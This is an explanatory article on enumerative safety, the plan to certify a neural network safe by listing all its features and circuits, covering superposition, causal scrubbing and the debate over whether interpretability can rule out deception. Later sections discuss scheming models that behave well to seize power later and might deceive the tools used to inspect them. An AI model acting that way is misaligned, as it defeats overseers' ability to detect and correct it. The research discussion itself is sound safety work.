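# Enumerative safety and the retreat from full reverse-engineering of neural networks

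## Features, circuits and superposition

Enumerative safety is a proposal for certifying that a neural network is safe. If researchers could list every unit of meaning inside a network, and the circuits that join those units, they could show that nothing on the list carries out a dangerous behaviour. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out the idea in 2022 and 2023. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's internals to work out how it computes its answers. Many people in the field aimed to understand networks fully. By the end of 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had publicly given up that goal, while other groups kept it.

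### Reading a network instead of testing it

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 3 and −4 and no bias outputs 2 when it receives 2 and 1 (6 − 4 = 2), and 0 when it receives 2 and 2 (6 − 8 = −2). A neuron's output is called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, whereas the activations depend on the input. The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers with one dimension for each neuron.

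Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, so its builders do not know in advance what it will compute. They can study its behaviour by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, contrast this approach with the mechanistic one, which aims to specify the network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

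Reverse-engineering a neural network is usually compared to reverse-engineering software. A programmer who has only the compiled version of a program can still recover what it does by studying the machine instructions. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's weights to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. An instruction such as "y = x + 5" means little without knowing what x and y stand for, and a weight means little without knowing what the activations it connects represent. For this reason, Olah had split the job into two hard steps in an earlier talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*: understand all the neurons, then understand the weights that connect them.

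### Features and circuits in a vision model

The most detailed early example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours examining its neurons one by one. They proposed that the basic unit of such a network is the feature, something meaningful that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. They took a feature to be a direction in a layer's activations, which means a particular combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron.

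Curve detectors are that simple case. In one of the early layers, certain neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. To check this reading, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and found that each neuron fired only near its own orientation. When they rotated photographs, one detector's response weakened as its neighbour's grew. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their account of how the detection works, and report that it closely mimicked the original. This is stronger evidence than a set of images that make a neuron fire, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to yield a working copy.

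A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. The curve detectors take most of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, in which the positive weights trace a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the later neuron. In a later layer, a car detector combines window features at the top of its field of view with wheel features at the bottom. In each case, someone who already knows what the features are can read the algorithm from the weights.

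The definition of a feature is less settled than these examples suggest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would count an arbitrary mixture of cat and car as a feature. The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude properties that a network has learned but humans do not understand. The third, which they adopted tentatively, is any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply when listing all the features of an actual network.

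### Why a list of neurons is not a list of features

If each neuron represented one feature, listing features would be laborious but straightforward. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article to *Zoom In*, says that meaningful neurons with meaningful connections would open a path to completely reverse-engineering networks. Bereska and Gavves similarly write in their review that full interpretation would then be as tractable as describing every neuron and its connections.

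Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a common theme and found none; the neuron responds to whiskers and, separately, to shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that cannot be considered separately. The problem is worse in language models, where neurons with one clear meaning appear to be rare.

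The car detector suggests why this happens. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The word now means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, with some interference between them. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same spot, so later layers can usually distinguish the two, and sharing neurons leaves others free for other uses.

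High-dimensional spaces have a lot of room for superposition. At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how the storage works. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs to keep track of three features. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

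- feature 1 points along (1, 0);
- feature 2 points along (−0.5, 0.87);
- feature 3 points along (−0.5, −0.87).

To store an input, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results, which gives two numbers. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this pair with the feature's arrow, which measures how far the pair points along that arrow. An arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) with either of the others. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

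| Active features, each at strength 1 | Stored pair | Raw readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is perfect because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. With two active, the readout recovers the right features at half their strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the network gives the same output as when no feature is active.

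Whether superposition benefits a network depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the network can represent the third feature with little added distortion. If each is active half the time, 57% of those inputs contain two or three features and are reconstructed with distortion. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Language has many such features. For example, almost no sentence mentions any given minor public figure.

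The first neuron takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for either of the others. The second takes the value 0 for feature 1 and opposite values for features 2 and 3. The layer holds three features, but inspecting its two neurons individually would produce a list of two items, neither of which is a feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn superposition through training. They gave a tiny network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, a layer of 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 sparse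 features, at least approximately, so networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Unrelated circuits may also share neurons.

These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons in real networks fit the theory but do not prove it. Bereska and Gavves write that such neurons could also arise because features lie at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons, or because random noise during training leads a network to spread one feature over many neurons. On any of these accounts, researchers cannot count a network's features by counting its neurons. They have to search for the directions that represent features, which they later did mainly with sparse autoencoders, and under superposition they do not know beforehand how many there are.

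### Average claims and universal claims

Testing a model takes less work than finding its features, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test prompts and sees no harmful answer. This suggests that failures are rare, on average, for similar prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of real use, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 0.3%. For a service that handles a billion queries a day, a 0.3% rate would mean three million failures daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

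Better statistics can narrow the gap. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each query would produce the bad behaviour, rather than only whether it did, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries in the sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release a model. But the method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and they found that forecasts can be sensitive to the particular test set. An attacker looking for weaknesses would violate that assumption by choosing queries deliberately rather than at random. A model that behaved well only in circumstances resembling its tests would also pass.

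When a single failure could be catastrophic, certifying a model as safe requires a universal claim, meaning that no possible input makes the model do X. A low average failure rate is not enough. Testing cannot establish a universal claim, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^470 different prompts of only 100 pieces. Olah came to think that even realistic inputs vary in far too many ways to cover, though he had once favored considering only those. He proposes studying the weights instead, since they are finite in number and determine what the network does on all inputs. He expects this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

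The three arrows show what such a proof looks like. The raw readout for feature 3 equals its own strength, minus half the strength of feature 1, minus half the strength of feature 2. Strengths are never negative, so if feature 3 is absent, its readout cannot rise above zero, however strong the other two are. This proves a claim about infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. But if the layer also stores a fourth feature that nobody has found, with an arrow 30 degrees from that of feature 3, the proof fails. When the fourth feature is active alone at full strength, the readout for feature 3 is 0.87 even though feature 3 is absent.

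The argument requires a complete list of features, and even the curve detectors fall short of that standard. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not fully rule out some rare other stimulus that makes these neurons fire, and that many of the smaller weights leading into them remained unexplained. Those gaps are minor when describing typical behaviour, but a universal claim requires closing them, in networks vastly larger than InceptionV1. The remaining questions are whether a complete list of features could support a universal claim about the safety of a real model, and why several leading researchers stopped aiming for such a list.

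## 2019 to May 2023: The case for certifying a model by listing its features

### Auditing before release

In 2019, Chris Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked to understand the internals of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post from that year, describes how he thought this work could make very capable AI systems safer. The post followed long exchanges with Olah, but it includes a warning that it is an interpretation of his beliefs and might not match them.

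Olah ranked auditing first among the four benefits in the post. Before releasing a model, developers would examine it with every interpretability tool they had. If the model had learned to pursue a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Olah wanted audits to catch such problems reliably. His team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives the altered network and has to study its internals to work out what changed, without looking at the images it gets wrong.

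The game tests whether someone can find a fault that is known to exist. Certifying a model is harder because the auditor has to show that no fault remains, which requires explaining the whole network. Olah thought such an explanation was possible, and according to the post, this belief was one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety. He thought the recovered code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but would be readable and faithful to the network. Recovering it would take a lot of effort, perhaps including inspecting every neuron.

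The post also reports that auditing could help a great deal as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah had found that better vision models had clearer concepts, but he expected this trend to stop at around human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but alien to people. Both reservations apply most to very capable models, where a certificate would matter most.

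### From every input to every feature

By September 2022, Olah was at Anthropic, and superposition made it hard to inspect a network neuron by neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* mainly reports experiments with tiny networks, but its section "The Strategic Picture of Superposition" explains their purpose. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They wrote that nobody knew how to show this, and that the most promising approach they saw was to list all of the model's features.

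Elhage and colleagues' argument depends on the words "for every", which logicians call a universal quantifier. Testing cannot cover every input, but with a complete list of features, researchers could replace "for every input" with "for every feature" and check the list entry by entry. Checking all the features and their connections could show that the network contains no circuit of a certain type. They called the list a significant step towards such a result, a weaker claim than saying it would be enough.

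They also hoped that a list would reveal "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to look for. A developer who tests for deception has to suspect it first and then write prompts that might bring it out. Probes have the same limitation, because a probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept that someone has already chosen. A person reading a complete list would come across a dangerous entry without having suspected it, provided they could tell it was dangerous.

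A complete list of features would make it easy to check whether a model has one for deceptive behaviour, but Elhage and colleagues conceded in a footnote that they expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model that detects fraudulent emails, for example, needs some representation of fraud. They therefore suggested the subtler claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. The fraud feature may feed the circuit that flags suspicious emails, but it must not feed the circuits that determine what the model tells its user.

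This makes the job much larger, because two layers with a million features each have a trillion possible connections between them. Most of these may be negligible, but someone has to show that before ignoring them.

### Why a list would undo superposition

Elhage and colleagues use "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers list all of a network's features. They treat listing the features and removing superposition as equivalent problems. If a network has no superposition and its features line up with its neurons, the list of neurons is the list of features. Conversely, anyone who has the list of features can usually undo the superposition by using a set of mathematical techniques called compressed sensing to work out which few features produced a layer's activations. The result describes a larger imaginary network in which each feature has its own neuron.

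In the earlier example of three features stored as arrows in two dimensions, the simple readout recovers features 1 and 2 at only half their strength when both are fully active. Someone who knows all three arrows can instead look for the smallest set of features that produces exactly the stored pair of numbers. This search correctly returns features 1 and 2, each at strength 1. It fails only when all three features are active, because a smaller set then produces the same pair of numbers. This is rare when features are sparse, which is why Elhage and colleagues say the method works "with high probability".

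The result is worse if the list is incomplete. When the undiscovered fourth feature from the earlier example, 30 degrees from feature 3, is fully active and the known features are inactive, the method assigns a strength of about 1.15 to feature 3 and about 0.58 to one of the other known features. These wrong strengths reproduce the stored pair exactly, so checking the reconstruction would not reveal the mistake.

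Superposition also undermines simpler safety checks. A researcher worried about manipulation might record a model's activations on known examples of it, then measure whether the activations on a new input point in a similar direction. Elhage and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because in superposition the directions of unrelated features can partly overlap. Researchers also cannot find the features one at a time, removing each direction from the activations before they search for the next. In the three-arrow example, removing the direction of feature 1 leaves only the second number of each pair, where features 2 and 3 have exactly opposite values.

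### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to solve superposition: training models without it, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two. All three seemed possible if the model's performance didn't matter, but very difficult for modern language models that have to compete with others.

Training a small network without superposition is fairly easy. Developers add a penalty that grows with the total size of the activations, so the network drops features that improve its performance too little to offset the penalty. The network then performs somewhat worse, and for a language model the drop in performance could be large. Language models store information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads). With features this rare, superposition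 may let a model perform like a much larger one.

Elhage and colleagues thought competitive models without superposition remained plausible, and gave "mixture of experts" models as an example of why. Computation ultimately limits a model's size more than the number of neurons does. In a mixture of experts model, the neurons form blocks, and only a few blocks run on any given input. Neurons that deal with Harry Potter can stay idle while the model processes a scientific paper. The model can therefore have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, and has less need to share them between features. Elhage and colleagues said they did not necessarily think this was the right path.

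Searching for features after training leaves the model as it is, so its performance does not suffer. The search starts with a table of recorded activations, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Researchers then look for two other tables that, multiplied together, reproduce the first:

- one gives the strength of every feature on every input, and consists mostly of zeros because features are sparse;
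- the other gives the direction of every feature, as a combination of neurons.

In the three-arrow example, the second table has three rows, one for each arrow. An input with features 1 and 2 fully active has the strengths 1, 1, 0. Mathematicians call this sparse coding or dictionary learning. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions form an overcomplete basis. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn both tables at once. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues mention that Sharkey and colleagues had used one to extract features from toy models, with preliminary success.

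This route has its own drawbacks. Nobody knows how many features to look for, whereas in a network without superposition the number of neurons would determine this. The features found are "virtual neurons" that do not match the network's actual components, so researchers have to relate two descriptions of the same network. The problem is also large. The table for a very large language model might cover millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and the search might need a thousand times as many features as neurons, or more. Finally, the search comes too late to influence the model. Interference between features discourages superposition somewhat during training, but researchers who search afterwards have to deal with however much is left.

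The two approaches could be combined by training a model to have less superposition and then searching for the features still in superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected a small reduction to barely affect performance, because training should settle on the amount of superposition at which performance is best, and slight changes near that point make very little difference. The reduction might make the search easier, but the search would still be necessary.

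"Toy Models of Superposition" gives as its main reason for hope that superposition appears and disappears abruptly in toy networks as features become more or less sparse. If large models behave the same way, it may be possible to eliminate superposition entirely rather than just reduce it. The paper also argues that a model without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed poorly, because researchers would know its true features and could check their methods against them.

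Elhage and colleagues also considered a shortcut, which was to understand a model on only one narrow type of input, using what the paper calls a local basis. This might be possible because, in some of their experiments, features that often occurred together ended up at right angles to one another and so did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought a local basis was not enough for safety, which requires explanations that hold for all the inputs a model normally receives and for unusual ones as well. A list of features drawn from legal contracts might describe the model well on contracts but leave out features that use the same directions and become active only in computer code. As with a set of test prompts, researchers would learn little from it about inputs unlike those they had studied.

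### The plan as a "north star"

Olah returned to the argument in a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, and in an informal note that May, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). In the note, Olah calls the plan a "north star" for the team's research and writes that it has a significant chance of failing but would contribute greatly to safety if it worked.

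The aim was to be able to say that a model would never lie or never manipulate people. In the talk, Olah gave both the form of this claim and his best guess at how to support it:

- The claim: in every situation that the model could be in, it never deliberately does X.
- The support: no feature takes part in the model deliberately doing X.

The second statement is about circuits as well as features, as in the earlier footnote. The word "deliberately" narrows the claim by excluding unintended falsehoods, such as a wrong date that a model repeats from its training data. In the note, Olah says that this restriction is perhaps the only thing that makes the problem slightly easier, and that how to formalize it is very unclear.

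He named two obstacles in the talk, superposition and scale, and was much more worried about superposition. He asked how researchers could know that they had found everything, and how they could rule out a feature that is very rarely active but makes the model behave totally differently. The circuits researchers had understood so far were tiny compared with a language model, but he was more optimistic about scale, mainly because he thought features would turn out to be organised.

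*Interpretability Dreams* develops this hope. A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, so a bare list would be too long for anyone to understand. But features often come in families, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which differ only in orientation. In language models, Anthropic researchers had found neurons that seemed to stand for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 500 tokens in 20 languages, a reader could understand all 10,000 features by understanding one rule with two variables. Olah compares this to a database, which people can understand despite its many entries because the entries are structured.

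The weights may also help sort the features. Some vision models have separate branches, and similar features tend to gather in the same one. Researchers found a similar grouping in models without branches by looking at which features were strongly connected. The grouping into branches breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition, and most of Olah's examples come from vision models. Grouping features into families also saves work only if the members of a family behave alike, and for a safety claim, a rare member that behaves differently could be the one that matters.

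His other hope was universality, the idea that different models learn the same features and circuits. Simple edge detectors appear in many vision models, and Olah says many other features seem to recur too. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and reuse it across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and, as he and his colleagues wrote in 2020, hope that these stopped changing every year. Universality would make it easier to list a new model's features, but researchers would still need to make the list, since the model could have a dangerous feature that earlier ones lacked.

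AI systems could also interpret many of the features. Olah mentioned early work on this by Bills and colleagues and thought it could become very important, although the methods he knew of still required solving superposition. He preferred that humans do the analysis if possible, because anyone who uses one AI system to audit another needs a reason to trust the auditor. He feared that ways around this problem would tend to fail in the same circumstances as other safety measures.

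### The name "enumerative safety"

The idea appears in the strategic section of *Toy Models* and again in *Interpretability Dreams*, but neither text calls it enumerative safety. The phrase was in use by August 2023, when the critical post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* mentioned it. A month later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) called enumerative safety an ambitious dream of the field and credited it to Elhage and colleagues. It is unclear who coined the phrase, and *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says only that the approach "came to be known" by that name.

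The version described in *Securing the Future of GenAI* lacks some of the original caution. It treats a model as safe because all of its features are safe and desirable for the task. By that standard, a fraud detector would fail for having a feature that represents fraud, which is the mistake that the footnote in *Toy Models* was meant to prevent. This version would also count a model as unsafe if the behaviour of any feature is unknown. That strict rule fits the original argument, since nobody can make a claim about every feature while some remain unexplained.

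### Six premises

Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah set the argument out step by step. It needs at least six premises, and all of them must be true to conclude that a model never deliberately does X. If any premise is false, the list of features may still help an auditor find faults, as in the 2019 game, but it cannot show that there are none.

1. The network's computation consists of features. Elhage and colleagues had only a tentative definition of a feature, and said that the idea of features as directions "isn't a trivial claim". They suspected that networks make little use of other kinds of representation, but left the question open. Olah said in his talk that he thought of a feature as a fundamental unit of a network's computation and did not know how to define that properly.

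2. The list of features is complete. This is the premise that they worried about most. Superposition hides both the features and their number, and as the fourth arrow shows, a missing feature can also lead researchers to misread the ones they have found.

3. Researchers understand every feature on the list correctly. Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in language models seem to have a clear meaning when they are most active, but respond to other things at lower levels. Olah gave an example from vision models. Just before the layer that detects dog heads, there is a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer would seem to find a dog-head detector, even though the network has not yet put the parts together. Both raised these points as general hazards of interpretability and did not tie them to the safety argument.

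4. Researchers understand how the features interact. The footnote about deception depends on this, since it turns a claim about features into one about circuits. It is also where Olah's concern about scale applies. Checking the features separately would not be enough, because harmless features can combine into something harmful. A model may need to represent both a person's fears and ways of persuading people, for example, and still should not use the first to choose among the second.

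5. The result holds for inputs unlike those that the researchers studied. Elhage and colleagues rejected local bases for this reason, and Olah stressed that safety depends on the worst case. Searching for features after training makes the premise harder to satisfy, because the search can only find features that are active in the recorded data. If a feature is active on one token in ten billion, a random sample of a billion tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it altogether.

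6. Researchers can recognise the dangerous pattern when they see it. Olah admitted that he did not know how to define a deliberate failure, and the footnote does not say which circuits X, Y and Z would be. The 2019 post had already raised two further problems, that a very capable model might use concepts alien to people, and that it might try to deceive the tools used to study it. In either case, a dangerous circuit could be on the list in full and still look harmless to the people reading it.

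## August 2023 to June 2024: What an explanation would have to prove

The argument for enumerative safety depends on researchers understanding every feature correctly and knowing how the features interact. They need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. Until 2022, they mostly devised a separate test for each explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a general test, and the results helped persuade some of the test's inventors to give up interpretability research.

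### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, based the test on a simple idea. If an explanation says that some information inside a network is irrelevant, scrambling that information should do no harm. The test has three steps:

1. Researchers state the hypothesis as a diagram of simple calculations and match each calculation to a part of the network. The hypothesis treats every unmatched part as irrelevant.
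2. They run the network on an input, but replace its activations with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis says that a part only checks whether a number exceeds 3, the replacement can come from any input that gives the same result on that check. For an irrelevant part, it can come from any input at all. Researchers work backwards from the output and make every replacement that the hypothesis allows.
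3. They measure how well the network still performs.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and researchers hypothesize that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), they can replace A's activation with the one from the input (8, 0, 4), because 8 also exceeds 3. They can replace C's activation with one from any input. If A also records how far the first number exceeds 3, and D uses this, the replacement will make the network's answers worse and show that the hypothesis is wrong.

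Other researchers often tested a part's importance by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objected that this can put the network into states that never occur normally, so its performance may change for reasons unrelated to the part's importance. An activation taken from another input is within the range the rest of the network normally receives, but it carries no information about the current input.

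The test gives a single score, the share of loss recovered, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The score is 100% if the network's loss is unchanged, and 0% if the loss is as high as when researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs.

Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Its main claim was that three attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, supply the answer. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks the nesting. Two further claims described where the heads get this information. The main claim scored 88% with one of these added and 84% with the other, and all three claims together scored 72%. The score fell as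 claims were added because a more specific explanation allows more replacements.

The second test concerned induction, which lets a model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. The simple account of the heads responsible recovered only 35% of the loss in a small language model. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account, for example by letting a head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. Some of this improvement came from weakening the hypothesis, since the revised account rules out fewer of the paths along which information could flow.

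Even a perfect score would not prove an explanation correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a part of the network detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out a circuit that normally suppresses another. Because the test only uses inputs from a chosen dataset, it gives little evidence about unusual ones.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the work, reviewed it in January 2024 and called its negative results its core contribution. He wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that he wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability. Another commenter replied that people had since used causal scrubbing on tiny models with decent success, and that an existing explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

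### Whether an audit could find deception

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, from August 2023, argued that even good explanations might not help with safety. Segerie called enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because he thought whether a feature is dangerous was the wrong question to ask. The dangerous properties he had in mind, such as hacking ability or a model's awareness of its own situation, are built from many ordinary features. A model's awareness of its situation, for example, might include the date, its location and what its users need, and removing those features would make the model less useful.

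Elhage and colleagues had already accepted that a safe model may represent bad behaviour, and had proposed checking circuits as well as features. Segerie thought this did not help, because deception can arise from how harmless parts interact with each other and with the outside world. A model could also follow instructions in a book, and some of its reasoning would then happen outside the network.

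He was equally doubtful about auditing for deception. The main worry was deceptive alignment, also known as scheming, in which a model behaves well because it has worked out that doing so will help it pursue other aims later. Segerie quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued that such a model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle. An auditor could then read the model's current thoughts perfectly and still find no sign of deception. Segerie expected that if Google DeepMind ever discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably contribute more to the discovery than interpretability.

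Some replies defended interpretability without defending enumerative safety. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, so researchers should not have to justify basic science by its expected applications. Abram Demski agreed that enumerative safety was a bad plan, at least in the version Segerie attacked, but thought the poor quality of existing work was a reason to do better work. In a later review of his own post, Segerie said he might have been wrong about whether researchers could list a model's features, and that calling deception audits "out of reach" had become a little too strong. He still thought a labelled feature would not reveal whether a model merely knows about lying or actually lies.

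Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on causal scrubbing, commented on Segerie's post that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". He said success would mean that researchers could explain 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. Roughly, if they replaced the whole model with such explanations, the result should perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. Greenblatt thought this would mean recovering well over 99% of the loss. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation would be at least 200,000 pages long.

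He insisted on random parts because researchers usually choose to explain parts that look understandable. He estimated that the work on curve detectors explained about 50% of the loss, but probably well under 10% of what training had achieved.

### Why a high score can hide a poor explanation

In December 2023, Greenblatt and Shlegeris discussed this standard with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue that Oliver Habryka moderated and took part in. The sceptics' main argument was that most of a language model's improvement in loss comes from easy things, such as common words and basic grammar, which small models also learn. Measured by loss, GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, is most of the way to GPT-4, but the remaining gap contains nearly all the abilities that might make a model dangerous.

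Suppose that guessing words by their overall frequency gives a loss of 7, a small model has a loss of 3.2 and a large one has a loss of 2. The small model closes 76% of the gap between guessing and the large model. If researchers replace the large model with their explanation of it and close 70% of the gap, they get a loss of 3.5. That is worse than the small model's loss, so they might have explained only grammar.

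Redwood's parentheses checker shows the same problem with a published loss. The loss on a sequence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right answer. The network's normal loss was 0.0003, so it gives the right answer a probability of about 99.97%, and an equally confident wrong answer has a loss of about 8.1. If half of the sequences are balanced, shuffling the correct answers makes the network wrong half the time and raises its average loss to about 4.1. The full explanation recovered 72%, which leaves a loss of about 1.1 (28% of 4.1). A program that gives each answer a probability of 50% on every sequence has a lower loss, 0.69.

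By this estimate, the explained network has a higher loss than a program that has no information about parentheses. It may still classify most sequences correctly, because a few confident mistakes are enough to produce a loss of 1.1. But the score of 72% depends heavily on the starting point. Shuffling a confident network's answers raises its loss far above that program's, so an explanation can recover a large share of the loss and still do worse than the program.

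Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large language model would have to recover about 99% of the model's loss. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's loss, measured against a baseline of very simple word statistics, would perform no better than the older GPT-3.5, though he wanted to check the numbers. An explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that had never raised a safety concern.

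Nanda called this "a compelling point" but was not convinced that explanations had to reach 99%. He thought GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 mainly because it got a few crucial things right, so an explanation of those things could be valuable even if it left out much else. He also suspected that the tests caused some of the damage, since replacing one part of a network can disturb others that depend on it. One of the sceptics replied that the damage might mean the explanation was wrong.

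Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. His students had tested it on ordinary text instead of selected examples, and their explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect. A more specific version of the explanation recovered only 30–40%. The sceptics doubted that such numbers were good enough and said the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

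They proposed a test that would exclude the easy part of the loss. Researchers could choose a task that a large model does much better than a small one, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and see whether an explanation recovers 80% of the difference. Nanda found the question interesting but was not very optimistic about the result. He was also pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would need about 99.9% to give confidence that a model was safe. One of the others suggested in reply that there was probably no single threshold, and that the evidence for safety would grow with the proportion of features explained.

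### Ruling out deceptive alignment

The sceptics also asked what researchers could conclude if interpretability worked much better. If researchers explained only some of a model's components, the rest could contain the scheming. If they explained all of them, they would have an enormous program whose variables made sense individually but could still interact in unforeseen ways that amounted to scheming. One sceptic doubted that even successful interpretability would make deceptive alignment seem more than ten times less likely. Such evidence would be valuable but far from a guarantee, since a tenfold reduction in the odds would lower an initial probability of 20% only to about 2.4%.

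Testing the tools would also be difficult. Researchers could train models to scheme and see whether interpretability tools detected the scheming. But if the people training the models could use only simple methods, the scheming might be easier to find than in a naturally deceptive model. If they could use any method, they might design the model to defeat tools that would have caught a natural schemer.

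The sceptics were more hopeful about finding deception than about ruling it out, and thought interpretability could help find inputs that make a model try to seize power. Habryka hoped for a simpler warning sign. Researchers might ask a model an innocuous question and see its neurons for murder and deception activate, which would be informative even if the method missed most forms of deception. Others replied that a probe would be simpler. One participant would trust a sparse autoencoder latent somewhat more than a probe, but expected deception to be split among many subtler features.

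In the comments on the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq raised another doubt, about whether such latents are the features that a model uses. He imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws an animal from them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". These would accurately describe the data, but the second half does not use the concept of a giraffe. Given suitable numbers, the second half could also draw a unicorn, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. Even a list of animals with every entry correct would therefore miss something the network could do.

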